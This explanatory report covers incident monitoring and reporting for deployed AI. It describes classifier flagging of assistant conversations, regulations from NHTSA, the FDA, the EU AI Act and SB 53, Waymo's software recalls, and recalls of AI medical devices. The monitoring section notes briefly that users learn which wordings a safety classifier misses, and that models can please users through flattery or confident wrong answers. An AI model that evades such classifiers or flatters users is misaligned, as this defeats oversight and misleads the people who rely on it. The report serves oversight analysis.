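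| 100 dangerous conversations | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| 200 dangerous conversations | 160 | 1,000 | 1,160 |

On the first day, the flagged share is about 11 times the true rate. When the harm doubles, flags rise by only 7%, which the provider could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The provider can correct for the classifier's known error rates, as developers do when a model grades test answers, but the result is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If that rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because more nurses have started asking about drug doses, the corrected estimate more than doubles even though the true rate of harm is unchanged.

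Reviewing a random sample of flagged conversations helps a lot. In a sample of 500, reviewers would find about 37 real cases on the first day and 69 after the harm doubled. Missed cases are harder to find because there are only 20 among nearly a million unflagged conversations, or one in 50,000. A sensible provider would concentrate this search on conversations that the classifier scored just below the threshold for a flag, though this won't find harms that the classifier can't detect. People who want forbidden help also learn which wordings the classifier misses, so the number of flags can fall while misuse rises.

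User reports help identify failures that annoy people, but they are much less useful for failures that please them, such as flattery or a confident wrong answer. A criminal who got help from a model has no reason to report it, and the victim of a scam may not know that the scammer used one.

Privacy limits this monitoring. Conversations with an assistant can include medical histories and legal problems, and people reasonably object to strangers reading them. Providers can have a model summarise conversations and show staff only patterns shared by many users, but rare harms may then not appear. Some business customers also have contracts under which the provider doesn't store their conversations, so nobody can search them later for harms that the classifier wasn't designed to detect.

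### Who must report an incident, and how fast

The table compares four sets of rules on incident reports.

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Named makers and operators of automated driving and driver-assistance systems | Crashes in which the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it | Five days for serious crashes; the 15th of the next month for lesser crashes of automated driving systems |
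| FDA device reports, stored in the MAUDE database | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to; manufacturers and importers also report malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days for manufacturers, or five working days when urgent action is needed; ten working days for hospitals |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; ten for a death; two for a widespread breach or serious disruption of infrastructure |
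| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | "Critical safety incidents", such as catastrophic harm, or an injury caused by losing control of a model | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The threshold for reporting an incident varies enormously between AI products. SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law would almost certainly not require a report if a chat assistant's bad advice led to one person's death from a heart attack. A robotaxi company, however, must report a crash that does $1,100 of damage to a fence.

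According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The duties in Article 73 and Article 72, which requires providers to have a monitoring plan, will probably begin on the later dates too. Both articles are in a different chapter and so seem to apply already, but they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that define those systems.

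Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

A reporting deadline also depends on the event it is counted from. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts from when a company receives notice of a crash, and notice includes news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits, even if the company hasn't checked them. This prevents a company from delaying a report by investigating slowly, but a company still can't report crashes it never hears of.

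Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes to NHTSA, which then extended the deadline to five days. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, that the agency often took several days to follow up anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash. A crash in Santa Monica, California, fits that account. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that a driverless Waymo struck a child near a primary school on 23 January 2026. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day. On 28 January, Waymo filed the formal report and NHTSA opened an investigation.

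However, the early call was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could say nothing for five days and still comply. Cruise admitted to submitting a false report about the woman its car dragged, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on companies' goodwill.

### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but the number of reports is a poor guide to which company's cars are safer, as the agency warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

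Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident descriptions that lack these figures only to classify causes, not to calculate incident rates.

Under-reporting is worst for driver-assistance systems. Most of these cars belong to private drivers, and some send little or no data to the manufacturer, which may learn of a crash only if the owner calls. Suppose two manufacturers each have 1,000 serious crashes with the system on. One learns of 90% through its cars' data connection, and the other learns of 30% from customers. The first reports 900 crashes and the second reports 300, so the first looks three times as dangerous only because it collects better data. Robotaxi companies monitor their fleets closely, so they probably miss far fewer crashes.

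Duplicate reports inflate the counts. A company may file several versions of a report as it learns more, and the car's manufacturer and the developer of its software might both report the same crash. NHTSA now generally accepts one report per crash unless the companies have different information, and it gives related reports a shared identifier. But NHTSA warns that this identifier may be missing or wrong if a field such as the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong.

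Until June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor. Now they can leave out a crash with damage of $1,000 or less if another vehicle hit theirs and nobody was hurt. A fall in reported crashes after that date may therefore not reflect better driving.

A report also doesn't establish what caused a crash. Companies must report crashes in which their vehicle made contact with something or allegedly contributed, whoever was at fault. Working out the cause requires the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and a description of events. Those are the three items that companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. When they do, an outsider can't tell whether one release of the software crashed more often than another.

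### Very few reports about medical AI

For medical devices, the bigger problem is a lack of incident reports. For *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the consultancy Hardian Health searched the FDA's databases for stand-alone AI software. It found ten product categories, covering 244 devices, with no adverse event reports or recalls. The devices included 83 that alert doctors to urgent scans and 32 that look for signs of cancer.

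At least one of these products has very likely contributed to harm. If each of the 32 cancer products read scans from 100 patients with tumours a year and missed five of the tumours, together they would miss 160 a year. Hardian Health concludes that neither manufacturers nor users are reporting errors, which seems the most likely explanation. The consultancy sells regulatory advice, so it has an interest in the subject. Some reports may also be filed under other product codes, but there would have to be a great many of them to change the conclusion.

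Some incidents probably go unreported because it is unclear what caused them. When software fails to mark a tumour and a radiologist misses it too, the radiologist may see the mistake as their own. The manufacturer may see it as part of the 5% miss rate it disclosed before release. Perhaps neither thinks the device malfunctioned, even though a patient has gone untreated. Individual doctors also have no duty to report to the FDA, and Hardian Health describes the website for voluntary reports as clunky.

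Products with many reports may have more conscientious makers. The manufacturer of RayStation, which plans radiotherapy, reported small problems more than 90 times, and HeartFlow, which makes software that models blood flow in the heart, reports possible missed diagnoses from its own reviews. A hospital that chose the product with the fewest reports could pick the one whose maker does the least to find problems. If almost nobody reports errors, the zero-event bound rules out very little, even after millions of scans without a report.

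### What outsiders notice

Some of the most useful evidence comes from people outside the company. The Austin school district's bus cameras, for example, recorded Waymos passing stopped school buses. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and stopped it, but had no driver to ticket. Neither event involved a crash, so NHTSA's order did not require a report. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice instead of a ticket, which at least creates a record.

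Emergency crews also see failures that a car's own data may not capture. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles and that companies had to address it quickly, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for two minutes may record only a short stop, while the ambulance crew knows that a patient was waiting.

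A company can miss such events in its own logs even when the cameras captured them. Engineers usually search the logs for things the software has identified, such as a stopped school bus, so they won't find a bus that the software misclassified as an ordinary parked vehicle. A camera on the bus doesn't depend on that classification, because the bus's own equipment registers when its stop sign is out.

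For hosted models, the outsiders are often relatives and journalists who learn about a conversation after it has ended. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI after finding months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. Their complaint alleged that OpenAI's automated system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company had warning signs in its live data, but his parents were the ones who connected the conversations with his death.

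Outside records can also help estimate how much a company misses. Suppose a company's logs show 40 cases of its cars passing stopped school buses, bus cameras show 30, and 12 cases appear in both. The logs caught 12 of the 30 that the cameras saw, or 40%. If that share holds for all cases, the total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

and the company has missed 60 of them. Ecologists use the same method to count fish.

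The calculation assumes that the two sources detect cases independently. If both are better at detecting cars that pass slowly in daylight, they will overlap more than independent sources would, and the true total will be higher than 100. The method also works only if outsiders share the time and place of each case and the company lets someone compare them with its logs.

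## From field report to recall: automated driving software

When a bus camera records a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus, the company has to find out whether the rest of its fleet would do the same. In the United States, it may also have to file a recall, even if it has already fixed every car. Waymo filed six recalls in 2025 and 2026 and handled some hazards much faster than others.

### From signal to remedy

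Suppose a fire crew reports that a robotaxi drove over its hose. The company would go through roughly these steps:

| Step | What the company does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the event | Finds the car's video for that time and place | The crew's report gives the wrong street |
| Search for similar events | Searches the fleet's logs and asks fire departments | The software labelled the hoses as shadows, so a search for "hose" finds nothing |
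| Find the cause | Replays the drive in a simulator, changing one thing at a time | Engineers find one cause and stop looking |
| Estimate severity and frequency | Works out how often cars cross hoses and what happens to the crews | Nobody knows how many hoses the cars have encountered |
| Limit exposure | Keeps cars away from streets with active fires | Fire departments don't share locations quickly enough |
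| Choose and test a remedy | Retrains the network and runs the regression suite | The new version also stops for painted lines |
| Deploy it | Updates the cars in batches | Some cars keep driving with the old version |
| Check that it worked | Compares crossings per hose encountered, before and after | There are too few encounters to tell |

The company may need to limit exposure before it finds the cause. If a search finds six hose crossings in 3 million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's average in the first half of 2026, would cross about eight hoses a week. If one crossing in 50 cuts off the water to firefighters inside a building, that would happen about once every six weeks, and retraining and testing a network could easily take longer than that.

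One kind of harm can also have several causes. One car might mistake the hose for a shadow, another might swerve onto it to avoid a fire engine, and a third might cross it because a remote employee said the road was clear. Fixing the first problem would not fix the other two.

### When US law requires a recall

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer must recall a vehicle or piece of equipment with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if nobody has been hurt. In 1975, in a case about General Motors truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. The court said that a significant number need not be large, and that it depends partly on how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safe driving. A steering column that breaks in one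 truck in 10,000 is therefore a much stronger case for a recall than a cup holder that breaks just as often.

What to compare a driving system with is less obvious. A human driver is the natural candidate, which may be why Waymo looked at human drivers' behaviour before its school-bus recall.

Once a maker decides that it has a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. Waymo used all five for a recall over flooded roads. It made the decision on Friday 24 April 2026 and reported it on 1 May, the date given in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). A company can investigate for weeks before the five days start, although NHTSA can penalise one that should have decided sooner.

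NHTSA's own investigators can start with very little evidence. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an investigation, after five reports that a clip on a child's car seat had broken. An engineering analysis looks more closely at how widespread and severe a problem is. The agency opened one the same day after 701 complaints about Honda engines that fail to restart after switching off at a stop. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. After a recall, investigators can open a recall query if they doubt that the recall covered enough vehicles or that the remedy works.

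If investigators find a safety defect, NHTSA can ask the maker for a recall. If the maker refuses, the agency can order one, and the maker can challenge the order in court. Makers usually file a recall before that point and call it voluntary.

NHTSA can demand a great deal of information during an investigation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo for the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered, video of every incident, an explanation of the software's decisions and details of any relevant changes planned for the next 120 days. A company that doesn't answer faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

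### The school-bus recall

According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault behind the school-bus recall came from a change to another part of the software. Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

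This was a regression that separate tests of the prediction method and the yielding feature might have missed. A simulated encounter with a stopped school bus could have revealed it, but only if the bus stayed stopped long enough for the car to set off again.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. The first related citation came three days later. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate of these incidents, found the cause and wrote a fix.

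NHTSA learned of the problem from a single media report that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around the front of a school bus, close to children who were getting off. It opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. The Atlanta incident may be separate from a similar one on 22 September, since the Atlanta car stopped before it moved off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very likely done something similar before.

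On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved the fix as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, and began analysing how much risk the behaviour posed. Waymo then tested the hotfix and installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, eight weeks had passed since the first known event, and the fleet had driven roughly 16 million miles. The filing mentions no restriction on driving near schools during that time, and it lists 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November.

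On 24 November, NHTSA's director of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The filing doesn't give the human figures or explain how much they mattered. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, but the board evidently didn't see this as a reason to avoid a recall. The published filing is dated 10 December, six working days after the decision, though that may be the date of a later revision.

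Every car had the hotfix two weeks before the board's decision, and Waymo owned all the cars, so it had no customers to notify. Its previous recall, in May 2025, also came after a software update. Waymo recalled 1,212 driving systems because they could hit gates and chains, but the recall covered only software older than a release from the previous November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

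The school-bus recall filing put a cause, a remedy and a completion date on the public record, so that others could check later events against them.

### Passings after the fix

By late November, the Austin school district had recorded 19 cases of a Waymo car passing a school bus. In one, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 cases happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Some of those five may have involved cars without the hotfix, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November.

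The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

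The hotfix probably couldn't have prevented this. It dealt with software that moved to get out of a bus's way, whereas here the car had stopped and a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm such answers, or make the car wait whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm. Making the car wait is safer around children, but it could leave the car stuck behind a bus with a broken arm.

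Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. This supports Waymo's view that human drivers set a low standard around school buses, but the remote assistant's answer was still a failure.

Whether the remedy worked also depends on what it was supposed to fix. In its filing, Waymo counts citations related to one software behaviour. NHTSA's December request covered any passing of a school bus with its stop arm out. By Waymo's definition, the January event may not be evidence about the remedy, although the danger to a child at the bus stop is much the same whatever the cause.

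On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later passings. Most of the incidents the agency identified in its investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix.

This shows that the problem continued, but the hotfix may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before the hotfix was complete, or about 18 million miles at two million miles a week. The fleet then drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone. If there were 30 passings before the hotfix and 60 after it, the rate per mile would have fallen by about two-thirds, even though two-thirds of the passings came after the hotfix. Sixty more passings would still be far too many for a problem that Waymo had reported as fixed.

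Miles are also a poor measure of exposure here, because school buses don't run on Sundays or during the summer holidays. The number of stopped buses each car encountered would be a much better measure, but only Waymo is likely to have it. Reports may also have become more complete as schools and journalists began to look for these events, which would make the later period look worse.

Waymo had little time to show that the hotfix worked before deciding on the recall. The 12 citations had come about once every three school days, so only about two more would have been expected between 17 November and 2 December, allowing for Thanksgiving. Even if the hotfix had changed nothing, there was about a 14% chance of seeing none. By the zero-event bound, showing that the citation rate had fallen by at least 90% would take about 93 school days without a citation, or half a school year.

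A company shouldn't wait half a year to install a promising fix, but it could keep extra precautions in place until it has evidence of whether the fix works. For a fix involving school buses, these might include more careful remote assistance or fewer trips past schools at busy times.

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo responded to some later hazards by restricting where its cars could drive. The table compares these recalls with the school-bus one.

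| Hazard and recall number | Cars | First event listed | Recall | Restriction | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | Decided 2 December 2025 | None listed | Installed 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads (26E026) | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Decided 24 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development in May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones (26E035) | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | Decided 8 June 2026 | After the April events, and again from 19 May | Installed 16–29 June 2026 |
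| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 4,488 | October 2026 | Filed 19 November 2026 | No freeway driving | Still in development in November 2026 |
| Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | Date not published | Filed 19 November 2026 | None reported | Complete by 6 November 2026 |

At least one local news story gave the June recall over construction zones the flood recall's number, but NHTSA's filings list them separately.

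The flood recall began with one event, in which an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather rules that day to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. It decided on a recall four days later, compared with ten weeks for the school bus recall.

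A restriction like this works immediately, even if engineers don't know why the software makes the mistake. But it depends on predicting where the hazard will be, so weather rules wouldn't help if a water main burst on a sunny day. NHTSA's letter therefore treats the restriction as an interim remedy and requires Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

The construction-zone recall took longer. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards,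 or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The update improved the software's recognition of construction zones, made the cars slow down if they might be in one, and changed the software's priorities. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, while it was still updating the last cars.

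These 13 events happened on only three days. Seven cars entering closed lanes on one day are much weaker evidence about the long-term rate than seven cars on seven days, because one badly placed row of cones might account for all of them. When events cluster like this, a quick local response can also prevent much of the harm. If the operator had closed that stretch of freeway to the rest of the fleet after the first car's mistake, the other six might never have entered.

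Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight events involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country the following week. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes that suspension as voluntary. The DMV could act within two days of the latest incidents because it controls Waymo's permits, whereas NHTSA usually has to investigate a defect before it can order a remedy.

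Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The first covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on a remedy. The second followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer until something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars for that problem on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

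It isn't clear how far the June remedy failed. It may have fixed the mistakes that Waymo found in the spring but left others that lead vehicles into closed lanes. Claims Journal reports that Waymo attributes the new recall to "unusual circumstances". But the company listed 13 events between 11 April and 18 May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November, both periods of less than six weeks. Without the number of freeway miles, nobody outside Waymo can turn those counts into rates, but they give no reason to think that the problem had nearly disappeared.

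The DMV was right to look at the incursions together, because a regulator protecting road workers needs to know how often cars enter closed lanes, whatever the reason. Engineers still need to separate a missed cone from a badly chosen lane change, since each needs its own fix. If the June remedy had come with a target for total entries into closed lanes per thousand closures encountered, Waymo might have recognised sooner that the remedy wasn't enough.

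### Recalls despite a low crash rate

Waymo defends its overall record while recalling its cars. In Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company says it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and that high standards require it to recognise when its cars should do better. These positions are compatible because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers and still have a defect that makes it more dangerous than it needs to be.

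Crash statistics are also a poor way to find such a defect. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 100 stopped school buses a year and one passing in 2,000 injures a child. The defect would injure one child every 20 years on average, too few to detect in the crash rate of a fleet that already has dozens of injury crashes a year. In a fleet ten times as large, it would injure one every two years.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers helps decide whether its cars should be on the road at all, but comparing the same cars with and without a defect is a better way to decide whether the defect needs fixing. Waymo makes this second comparison in its school-bus filing when it acknowledges that driving past a stopped bus may be riskier than staying stopped. Waymo adds that the car's sensors could still detect people as it passes. That probably lowers the risk, but a child who has learned that traffic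 stops for the bus may run out without looking.

TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026) argues that Waymo wasn't ready for freeways, because construction zones are an everyday part of freeway driving. Waymo can fairly reply that it tested freeway driving for years and knows of no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane events. But its published crash comparison excludes freeways, and the autumn events have made TNW's criticism more convincing than it was in June.

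The Austin school district's request that Waymo pause its service at pick-up and drop-off times was harder to judge. Waymo was evidently still driving at pick-up time in January. A pause would have pushed some passengers into cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses and crash more often. Even so, the district seems to have had the better argument until Waymo could show that the hotfix worked, because the pause would have lasted only a few hours a day and Waymo's cars were already known to have passed school buses many times. Waymo restricted its cars after a single incident on a flooded road, although avoiding floods probably loses Waymo much less business than pausing on every school day would.

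But a crash that injures someone doesn't necessarily reveal a defect. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives more detail on the Santa Monica collision with a child. The nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, and it braked before hitting her.

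The NTSB and NHTSA are still investigating. They may conclude that a careful driver could not have avoided the child, or that 17 mph, though legal, was too fast beside a line of cars dropping off children. In the second case, Waymo's software may need a stricter requirement for driving near schools.

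## Corrections and recalls of AI medical devices

Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update all of them within days, but a maker of medical software often depends on hospitals to install a fix. The maker must also consider patients whose scans the faulty version has already analysed, because installing the fix won't reveal any tumours that version missed unless someone reads those scans again.

### From complaint to correction

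Suppose a hospital complains that the scan reader missed three tumours in a month, all in images from a new scanner. The complaint goes into the maker's quality system, the procedures it uses to control how it designs, makes and corrects its products. It might then go through these steps:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Complaint | Staff log it and decide whether to send the FDA an adverse event report |
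| Investigation | Engineers rerun the scans and find that the software crops the edge of images from this scanner |
| Health hazard evaluation | The maker estimates who could come to harm, how badly and how often |
| Correction | The maker tells hospitals to stop using the software with this scanner and to reread earlier scans, then sends an update |
| Corrective and preventive action | The maker adds the scanner to its regression suite and looks for the same cropping error in its other products |
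| Follow-up | The maker checks that every hospital has acted, and the FDA closes the recall |

According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a correction means repairing, relabelling or inspecting a device where it is, and can include monitoring patients. A removal means taking the device elsewhere to do such work. Most software fixes are corrections because they don't require moving the device.

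The FDA makes its own evaluation of the health hazard. It considers any injuries so far, the people at greatest risk, and how likely and how serious further harm would be. It then assigns the recall to a class. The examples here are only illustrations:

| Class | Risk to health | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | The software misses tumours, and doctors rely heavily on its marks |
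| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | The software misses tumours, but two doctors read every scan without seeing its marks first |
| III | Harm is unlikely | The software prints the wrong version number on its reports |

A recall's class can depend as much on the doctors as on the software. Suppose 20 hospitals use the new scanner, each sees ten patients with tumours a week, and the fault raises the software's miss rate from 5% to 15%. The software then misses 20 more tumours a week. If doctors find 19 of those 20 themselves, one extra patient a week goes undiagnosed, but if automation bias means they find only half, ten do. A maker that has tested only the software's accuracy can't tell which estimate is closer.

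A maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must report this to the FDA within ten working days of starting, even if a user's mistake caused the problem. For a Class III problem, the maker only has to keep a record. If a maker refuses to act on a serious hazard, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the device and warn users, and can later require a recall. The FDA rarely has to use these powers.

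An investigation may also find that the software wasn't at fault. In January 2019, HeartFlow's blood-flow analysis gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors found the result was wrong and urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, report that HeartFlow traced the error to an analyst. They argue that the FDA's database should not have recorded this as an injury, because the device didn't cause it. Their view seems too narrow if the analyst helped produce the result. The patient still received a wrong result, and the right corrective action might be better training or a second check.

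The last step, which the FDA calls an "effectiveness check", verifies that customers received the recall notice and acted on it. Depending on the recall, the maker contacts all customers, a sample of them or none. A hospital could install an update that doesn't fix the cropping error and still pass this check. The maker should therefore also run the updated software on scans from the affected scanner that contain known tumours, and confirm that the miss rate is back to 5%.

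### When a software update is a recall

Makers often update their software, and most updates are not recalls. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) explains the difference. A change is generally a recall if it corrects a violation of the law, such as a device not performing as its maker represented.

One of the FDA's examples is a blood test sold as having a sensitivity of 95%. If the maker restores the sensitivity to 95% after it has fallen to 90%, that is a recall, but raising it from 95% to 98% is an enhancement. Similarly, fixing drug pump software that fails to display the drug settings properly is a recall, while enlarging the display because users asked for it is an enhancement.

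Whether a device is recalled therefore depends on what its maker claimed it could do. If a maker claims that its scan reader finds 80% of tumours, and it does, the maker has no reason to recall it for missing the other 20%. A scan reader that finds 90% is a better product, but its maker may have to recall it if the claim was 95%. This limits how much recall counts can show about safety.

The distinction is harder to apply to AI because the same software can perform differently in different places. It might find 95% of tumours in the hospitals that tested it and 88% in a hospital with older scanners. If retraining raises the 88% to 95%, the maker could call that a repair or an improvement. The FDA treats a new kind of failure, or a rise in an existing one, as a sign that a device isn't performing as represented. That suggests the retraining is a recall if the maker offered the software for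 those scanners. But the maker decides first, and it has an obvious reason to call the change an improvement. It must report a correction meant to reduce a risk to health, whatever it calls the change.

### How often makers recall AI devices, and why

In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Their study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2025, found 182 recall events affecting 60 of the devices, or 6.3%. A recall that covered two devices counted as two events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delays or loss of function for 44. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards.

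About 43% of the events came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Part of that difference could arise because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues allowed for the devices' different ages by estimating how long they go without a recall, and the risk still seems to be highest early on. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with around 1.6% a year over the next two.

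A few devices account for many of the recalls. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 113 recalls of 40 devices, and one device had 27 of them. Some recalls were for problems unrelated to AI, such as lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, a weak battery and a probe handle that could crack. Others were closer to the failures people worry about, such as one device's low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis, and another's potential to bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans.

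Lin and colleagues attributed 75% of the recalls to software. That includes programs that were slow to start, which isn't an error by a trained model. None of the recall studies separates faults in the model from faults in the rest of the product, so they don't show how often the AI caused a recall.

Makers' own explanations have the same limitation. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (July 2025), Chen, Teng and colleagues examined the causes that makers gave for 162 recalls. Makers attributed 68 of them, or 42%, to software design, compared with 7% for other 510(k) devices. A large gap is unsurprising, since every AI device contains software and many other devices don't. The researchers also compared AI devices with software-related devices, for which the figure was 32%. But they assembled that group partly by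 searching recall records, including the stated cause, for the word "software", so the 32% means little.

Makers attributed only seven of the 162 recalls to software changes, fewer than one might expect given how easily retraining can cause a regression. The true number may be higher, because makers were still investigating 37 recalls and some may have filed a faulty update under "software design".

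### Missing studies, hardware and large companies

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Those companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may be part of the reason.

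Large companies' products may also get more use. Suppose two scan readers share a fault that appears once in 100,000 scans. The maker of one that reads 1,000 scans a year might wait a century to see the fault, while the maker of one that reads a million would see it about ten times a year. The analysis accounted for medical specialty and when the FDA cleared each device, but not for how much people used it or whether it included hardware.

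Hardware seems to matter a great deal to whether an AI medical device is recalled. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had reviewed. Makers had recalled 43 of them by August 2024. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for stand-alone software.

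Clinical studies could look more protective than they are if devices with hardware are recalled more often and studied less often. Suppose makers recall 12% of devices with hardware and 2% of those without, whether or not the devices were studied. If 60% of the unstudied devices include hardware but only 20% of the studied ones do, makers will recall 8% of the unstudied devices and 4% of the studied ones. The unstudied devices would look twice as risky even though the studies had made no difference.

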